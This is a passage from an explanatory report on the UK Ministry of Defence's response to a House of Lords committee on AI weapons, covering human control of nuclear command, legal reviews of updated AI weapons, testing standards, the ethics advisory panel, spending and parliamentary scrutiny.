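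The Ministry's promise rules out a weapon that nobody has tested or limited and that nobody will be accountable for, but it does not settle the cases people disagree about. Computer Weekly reported that Drone Wars UK called the Ministry's statements on AI weapons "vague to the point of meaninglessness", which is a slight overstatement.

### AI in nuclear command

The committee wanted much stricter limits for nuclear weapons, including a ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. Lisvane gave the House of Lords its reasons for the ban. He said AI could start arms races or make states more likely to use nuclear weapons in a crisis, partly because it would leave leaders less time to decide. An attacker might hack an AI tool or corrupt its training data. People might also treat its outputs as facts "when they are statistical correlations".

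He also conceded that AI could help early-warning systems detect an attack, help analysts compare intelligence from different sources, and protect the command network from cyberattacks. These benefits make a complete ban harder to defend, because a literal reading of it would require a government to give up software that detects intruders in its nuclear communications, even if that software had no influence on whether to launch.

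In a single paragraph, the Ministry of Defence said that the government had publicly committed to ensuring that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems. It added that the government was encouraging other nuclear states to make a similar commitment and would keep taking part in international discussions of the strategic risks from AI.

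"Political control" most naturally means that elected leaders, not machines, decide whether to use the weapons. The phrase barely covers the systems those leaders rely on to know what is happening. Suppose an AI system combines satellite and radar data and reports a 95% chance that missiles are heading for Britain, and the prime minister has to decide what to do. Britain has kept its promise, because a human has political control throughout. But if the system is wrong, because someone has tampered with it or because it was never trained on a particular kind of rocket launch, the prime minister may still make a terrible decision. All the dangers that Lisvane listed could arise in this way without any machine launching a weapon.

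Lord Stevens told peers who doubted the need for human control to look up Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was a false alarm. The case shows the value of having a sceptical human between the sensor and the leader, and a promise of political control does not guarantee that one will be there. Discussing a similar near miss, the Earl of Erroll said AI might have noticed the error sooner, or it "might have done the opposite".

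Britain may have less to fear from a false alarm than some other nuclear states. It always keeps a nuclear-armed submarine at sea, which an attacker would struggle to find, so a prime minister has less reason to retaliate before a warning is confirmed. The Ministry did not make this argument or explain which uses of AI it thought safe and which it would avoid.

Lisvane objected that the government accepted human control in nuclear command, control and communications but did "not commit to removing AI entirely". Because the consequences could be apocalyptic, he thought Britain should at least lead efforts towards a ban. He slightly overstated the government's promise, which covered the weapons but not the systems around them. In reply, Minto described the subject as "autonomous nuclear weapons", repeated the commitment and called on all other nuclear states to match it. This addressed the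 fear that a computer might launch a missile by itself, but Lisvane was also worried about computers that advise people.

The UN General Assembly took up the same problem on 1 December 2025, when it adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). According to the United Nations, the Assembly demanded that states maintain "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until they have eliminated nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* explains that this was the Assembly's first attempt to address these risks.

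The United States voted against the nuclear resolution. It also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, which it feared would lead towards global control of the technology. The broader resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, and Britain neither opposed it nor abstained. The US vote against the nuclear resolution suggests that the committee's ban would be hard to negotiate, though a government could cast such a vote without wanting machines to control its weapons. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) presents the nuclear resolution as a cautious step, limited by rivalry between states and by their uneven commitments.

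The UN General Assembly's demand is closer to the Ministry's position than to the committee's, because it allows AI in nuclear command. But the demand applies to the command systems, whereas Britain promised only political control of the weapons. A government that followed the UN wording would need people to oversee the early-warning system as well as the decision to launch.

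## How the promises could be checked, and how the committee judged the reply

The committee asked for several ways to check whether the Ministry keeps its promises, including legal reviews and spending figures. The Ministry agreed with most of them in principle but gave Parliament few dates, thresholds or standards to hold it to.

### Legal reviews of weapons that change

An Article 36 review, the legal check on a new weapon, is simplest when the weapon stays the same, as an artillery shell does. With AI, reviewers may approve one version of the software and the armed forces may be using another a month later. Some systems might also keep learning in the field, changing without anyone updating them.

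The committee wanted the government to show Parliament that it could review such weapons effectively, with thresholds for when a weapon needs a new review. The Ministry of Defence replied that its reviews were not simple "review and release" events. It said a new review would be appropriate if an update made "material changes to the nature" of a weapon, but did not say what counts as material. It accepted that learning systems might pose particular challenges and said its process would have to adapt.

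Suppose engineers retrain a drone that attacks tanks so that it also recognises military lorries. It still attacks vehicles, so its nature has arguably not changed, but it may now mistake civilian lorries for military ones. A threshold could settle such cases, for example by requiring a new review whenever retraining adds a type of target. Weapons that learn in the field are harder to regulate this way, because they change without an update that would trigger a review. The Ministry would have to re-examine them at intervals or stop them learning once in service.

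The reply set a lower bar for repeating tests than for repeating legal reviews. It said that a change in where or how forces use a system might require retraining and therefore retesting. On this wording, moving a weapon from open desert to a city could require new tests but no new legal review, even though the review is supposed to consider the circumstances of use. The Ministry might still order a new review, but the reply does not commit it to doing so.

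The question of when updated models need a new review is becoming more pressing. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Britain gained access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, which will let it train military AI on battlefield data. Data from a fast-changing war is most useful if engineers update their models often, and each update could make the last review out of date.

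At a May 2024 meeting of the Ministry of Defence's AI ethics advisory panel, participants said that future AI toolkits for project teams should include guidance on Article 36 reviews (*MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes*, 2024).

### Testing standards and the rulebook

The committee accepted that it may be impossible to test an autonomous weapon against every situation it could meet. It asked for standards covering, among other things, the quality and quantity of data, how people and machines work together, and how transparent and resilient a system is. It also wanted the Ministry to compare AI weapons with human-operated ones, since a weapon with known faults may still make fewer mistakes than a tired soldier.

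The Ministry of Defence said its processes were already robust and that it would review its standards and update them "as necessary". It would explore where AI outperforms people, but its priority was to get the best out of the two together, so it would assess whole teams of people and machines, including their training. Lord Lisvane objected that the reply did not explain how the Ministry would create the standards.

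Testing whole teams is a good idea. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of an American missile strike that killed at least 157 people at a school in Iran. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff had expected their AI targeting system to flag out-of-date intelligence. Testing the software alone might not have revealed that mistaken expectation.

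Testing also takes time. Lord Stevens, who was not on the committee, told the House of Lords that some in defence thought peacetime habits of minimising risk did not suit the growing threats. He said Parliament could accept more risk in trials. In May 2024, the Ministry asked the ethics panel how it should handle urgent wartime purchases of AI. Participants said the Ministry might need more explainable systems if there was less time for testing, but they thought it "questionable" to give up robustness and reliability for speed.

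The pressure for speed has grown since then. According to Drone Wars UK, the Ministry has given £100 million to Taskforce RAID, a new unit for rapid AI development, and ministers have exempted it from "standard financial and procedural controls". It is unclear from that phrase whether the exemptions affect safety testing.

The committee also asked how the Ministry would put its five ethical principles into practice at home. The Ministry's main answer was again its rulebook *Dependable AI in Defence*, a Joint Service Publication, so it applies to all the armed forces. Drone Wars UK had long called for such guidance and welcomed it. The Ministry had issued the rulebook internally by May 2024, ahead of the public version.

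Under the new arrangements, each defence organisation was to name a senior officer responsible for AI ethics, and the Army was preparing statements of compliance. The Ministry of Defence said it wanted to assure ministers "and, ultimately, Parliament" that its organisations were following the policy. The panel warned that ethical risk assessments should not become a "tick-box exercise".

Outsiders can learn from a published rulebook what project teams are supposed to do. To check whether the teams do it, outsiders would need to see the compliance statements, or at least know how many projects had failed an assessment. In its reply to the committee, the Ministry did not promise to release either.

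### The ethics panel

The Ministry most clearly did what the committee asked in publishing information about its AI Ethics Advisory Panel, which it set up in 2021 to bring in experts from universities, industry and civil society. The committee wanted the Ministry to publish the panel's terms of reference, membership, agendas and minutes, along with an annual transparency report. By the April 2024 debate the Ministry had published all of these except the agendas and the annual report, and it continued to publish minutes of later meetings.

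The committee also wanted the panel to examine autonomous weapons and the use of the ethical principles in armed conflict. The Ministry said the panel's terms already covered both. Those terms, set out in the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Expert Advisory Panel TORs* (2020), give the panel no power to make decisions. Under them, a senior official chairs the panel and is responsible for convening it and for the advice that reaches ministers. The panel's broad remit therefore has little effect unless the chair puts difficult cases on the agenda.

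The panel discussed the Lords report on 25 January 2024, while the reply was awaiting clearance. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024) records a comment that "Proceed with caution" mirrored the Ministry's approach. The reply ends with almost the same sentence. Either the Ministry borrowed it from the panel or the official taking the minutes used the Ministry's wording. In either case, the comment is poor evidence that the panel independently challenged the Ministry.

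According to the same minutes, participants said that more work was needed to understand what meaningful human control looks like for systems with different degrees of autonomy, yet the Ministry made this kind of control central to its reply a month later. Officials also said at the meeting that they were considering a paper by a panel member, Mariarosaria Taddeo, which described an ethics board with more power to decide. The board could set how far a project must satisfy the ethical requirements, depending on the project's risk.

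The panel met three times in 2024 but only twice in 2025, in February and December. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) show that members were still willing to criticise at the December meeting. They called it a "missed opportunity" that the government's Strategic Defence Review contained too little about the Ministry's responsibility for shaping law and norms on military AI. They also asked to meet more often. Officials promised a plan for regular meetings but could not yet say who would chair them.

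In 2026 Drone Wars UK reported that the Ministry had replaced the panel with an AI Expert Advisory Group, and commented that the Ministry apparently preferred experts to ethics. The old panel also had many experts, so the new name is weak evidence of that. The group's membership, and whether the Ministry publishes the group's minutes, will matter more.

### What Britain spends on military AI

The committee said that without figures it was difficult to tell whether Britain was spending an appropriate amount on defence AI. It asked the Ministry of Defence to publish the total every year in its regular statistics. The Ministry replied that a reliable total would be "extremely challenging" to produce, because AI is usually one component of a larger system. It compared the task to putting a price on the AI in a smartphone. It was looking for better methods in the medium term, including a separate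 category for AI in its purchasing records.

Two months later Lord St John told the House of Lords that he could not find out how much of the defence budget would go to AI weapons. Lord Minto replied that the Ministry had spent more than £54 million on AI research in the last financial year and £115 million over three years, during which annual spending had tripled. That would mean it spent about £18 million in the first year and £43 million in the second. Minto added that "probably" about £400 million was going to activities beyond research, but he did not say over what period.

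The Ministry could evidently count its research spending, so it could at least have published that figure every year. The £400 million sounds like a rough estimate, which supports the claim that a full total is hard to produce.

Stevens opposed the committee's recommendation, arguing that AI would become so embedded in everything that its cost would be "financially impossible to demarcate". He has a point, since a spending total could jump just because officials had relabelled an existing programme. A narrower series of figures, covering research and contracts mainly for AI software, would avoid most of this problem and still let Parliament see the trend.

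Ministers do publish large totals when they announce new money. Cole and Wilkinson report that the *Defence Investment Plan* of 2026 allocates over $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030. This presumably includes the cost of the drones and boats, so it doesn't show how much will be spent on AI.

### Scrutiny by Parliament and the public

The committee asked that Parliament have enough time and information to examine the Ministry's AI policy, and said that ministers must not use secrecy to avoid accountability. The Ministry said accountability to Parliament was "of paramount importance" and cited the evidence and private briefings it had given the inquiry. It said it would share "suitable information" about classified programmes through "appropriate mechanisms". Lisvane complained that the government had accepted the recommendation without showing how accountability would work.

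Private briefings let some members ask about secret work, but the Ministry decides what to tell them, and the members cannot repeat it to voters. The Earl of Erroll worried that Parliament is "no good at scrutinising at high speed" and might slow the armed forces down. His concern is a reason for Parliament to examine policies and testing rules in advance rather than individual purchases.

The committee also wanted the government to engage the public. The Ministry said it does not usually consult the public at large and relies instead on its ethics panel, events, academics and campaign groups. Lord Holmes suggested the Warnock commission as a better model, since its public discussion of IVF helped make a frightening technology acceptable.

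Other parliamentary committees have looked at military AI. The House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2024) records a hearing on 20 February 2024, the day before the Ministry published its reply. In July 2026 the Defence Committee heard from General Sir Richard Barrons, an author of the Strategic Defence Review, about the Digital Targeting Web.

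In 2026 the campaign group Drone Wars UK tried to fill some of the gaps in public information by publishing a list of 26 military AI programmes. It said the Ministry had refused to give any details of three Royal Air Force projects on the list, Deep Thought, Omnia and Organon.

### The debate of 19 April 2024

The House of Lords debated the report and the reply on a motion to "take note" of the report, which allows peers to discuss a subject without committing the government to anything. The House agreed to the motion without a vote. The committee's members spoke for themselves, though Lisvane's speech comes closest to a collective verdict.

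Lisvane gave the reply "two cheers". Apart from the promise of human control, he welcomed five things:

- possible training and licences for military operators of AI
- the commitment to apply the ethical principles
- the review of the ethics panel
- the Ministry's plans to keep ownership of its data and share data with allies
- the effort to make defence AI a more attractive career

He complained about the definition, the treaty, nuclear command, accountability to Parliament and the missing detail on standards. Overall he found the reply "of constructive intent" and hoped this did not sound too grudging. Most of the points he welcomed were plans and reviews. Three of his complaints concerned the proposals that would have limited the Ministry most.

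Lord Mitchell, a Labour member of the committee, was harsher. He called the reply "tepid and, on occasion, wrong", and said the government had "totally ignored" his request for a formal mechanism to keep the report up to date. That request does not appear in any of the 36 points the Ministry reprinted, so the Ministry may not have realised it had to respond. But Minto did not answer in the debate either, even though Mitchell asked him directly.

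Mitchell had a good argument for regular reviews. The committee's report mentioned Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, only in a footnote, and within months Nvidia was the third most valuable company on the American stock market. The committee had also missed Anduril, a Californian maker of AI weapons whose products Ukraine was already using. Mitchell was less fair when he doubted that the Ministry had heard the committee's suggestion of secondments from industry, since the reply promised more staff exchanges.

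Other members were more worried about falling behind. Lord Hamilton had feared that the committee would be "somewhat Luddite" and was relieved that it was not. He doubted that any new international law would come. Lord Houghton, who declared that he advised three companies with an interest in AI for defence, asked Minto to make sure that "undue caution" did not hold back progress. He complained that some of the expert witnesses were "technical doom-mongers" and that others made a living by turning the practical problem of managing a battlefield into an ethical puzzle. But he thought the need to keep humans pre-eminent was perhaps the committee's most important finding.

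Computer Weekly's *Lords split over UK government approach to autonomous weapons* (2024) described the debate as split between peers who wanted more caution and those who wanted less. That is roughly right, but the speakers also agreed on a lot. Hamilton and Houghton both wanted humans to keep control in important respects, and Lisvane accepted that AI could bring military benefits.

Lisvane ended the debate by saying he was certain the House would have to consider the subject again before long. On 8 September 2025 the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI) held an evidence session in the House of Lords on AI-enabled weapons, recorded in its *AI in Military and Defence* (2026). This was not a formal follow-up by the House, because all-party groups are informal and the government has no duty to reply to them.

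### Critics outside Parliament

Drone Wars UK called the reply "a public relations document" meant to sell existing policy to the media and the public. The group found little new in it, but was encouraged that the Ministry recognised the need for rigorous testing and for changes to weapons reviews. The Ministry would not have disputed that it was continuing its existing policy, because it argued that it already acted with caution.

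The group also said Britain had made "no effort" to engage governments that disagree with it. The Ministry emphasised its work with allies but also described its part in the Geneva talks, which include Russia. A fairer criticism is that the reply gave no plan for persuading such governments.

The reply names Israel only once, in an alphabetical list of the 16 "likeminded nations" in an American-led partnership. Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting 'responsibly' on military AI* nevertheless reported critics as saying that the reply highlighted Israel as a "key partner" on military AI, while Israeli forces were using AI to choose targets in Gaza. The critics' underlying point is stronger, because the Ministry promised to work with allies to identify any illegal or unethical use of military AI and hold those responsible to account, but did not say whether this would apply to a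 partner.

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told Computer Weekly that the reply left the problem of ethics "entirely under-addressed". She thought that talk of "responsible AI" had replaced harder ethical questions and let Western governments dismiss criticism by contrasting themselves with irresponsible rivals. She also shared the worry that human approval would become a formality. The Ministry could point to its five principles and the rulebook, and Schwarz was keen to see the new guidance. But although the Ministry said in its reply that the use of any weapon must be both lawful and ethical, it gave no example there of a lawful use that it would reject as unethical.

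By 2026 analysts were asking for some of the same things as the committee. Cole and Wilkinson called for mandatory testing and for transparency about how the Ministry applies its policy. They warned that without these, rapid investment in military AI might undermine the security it is meant to provide. Overton (2026), in *Britain's military AI revolution*, published by the charity Action on Armed Violence, raised concerns about secrecy, weak safeguards and the Ministry's reliance on private contractors.
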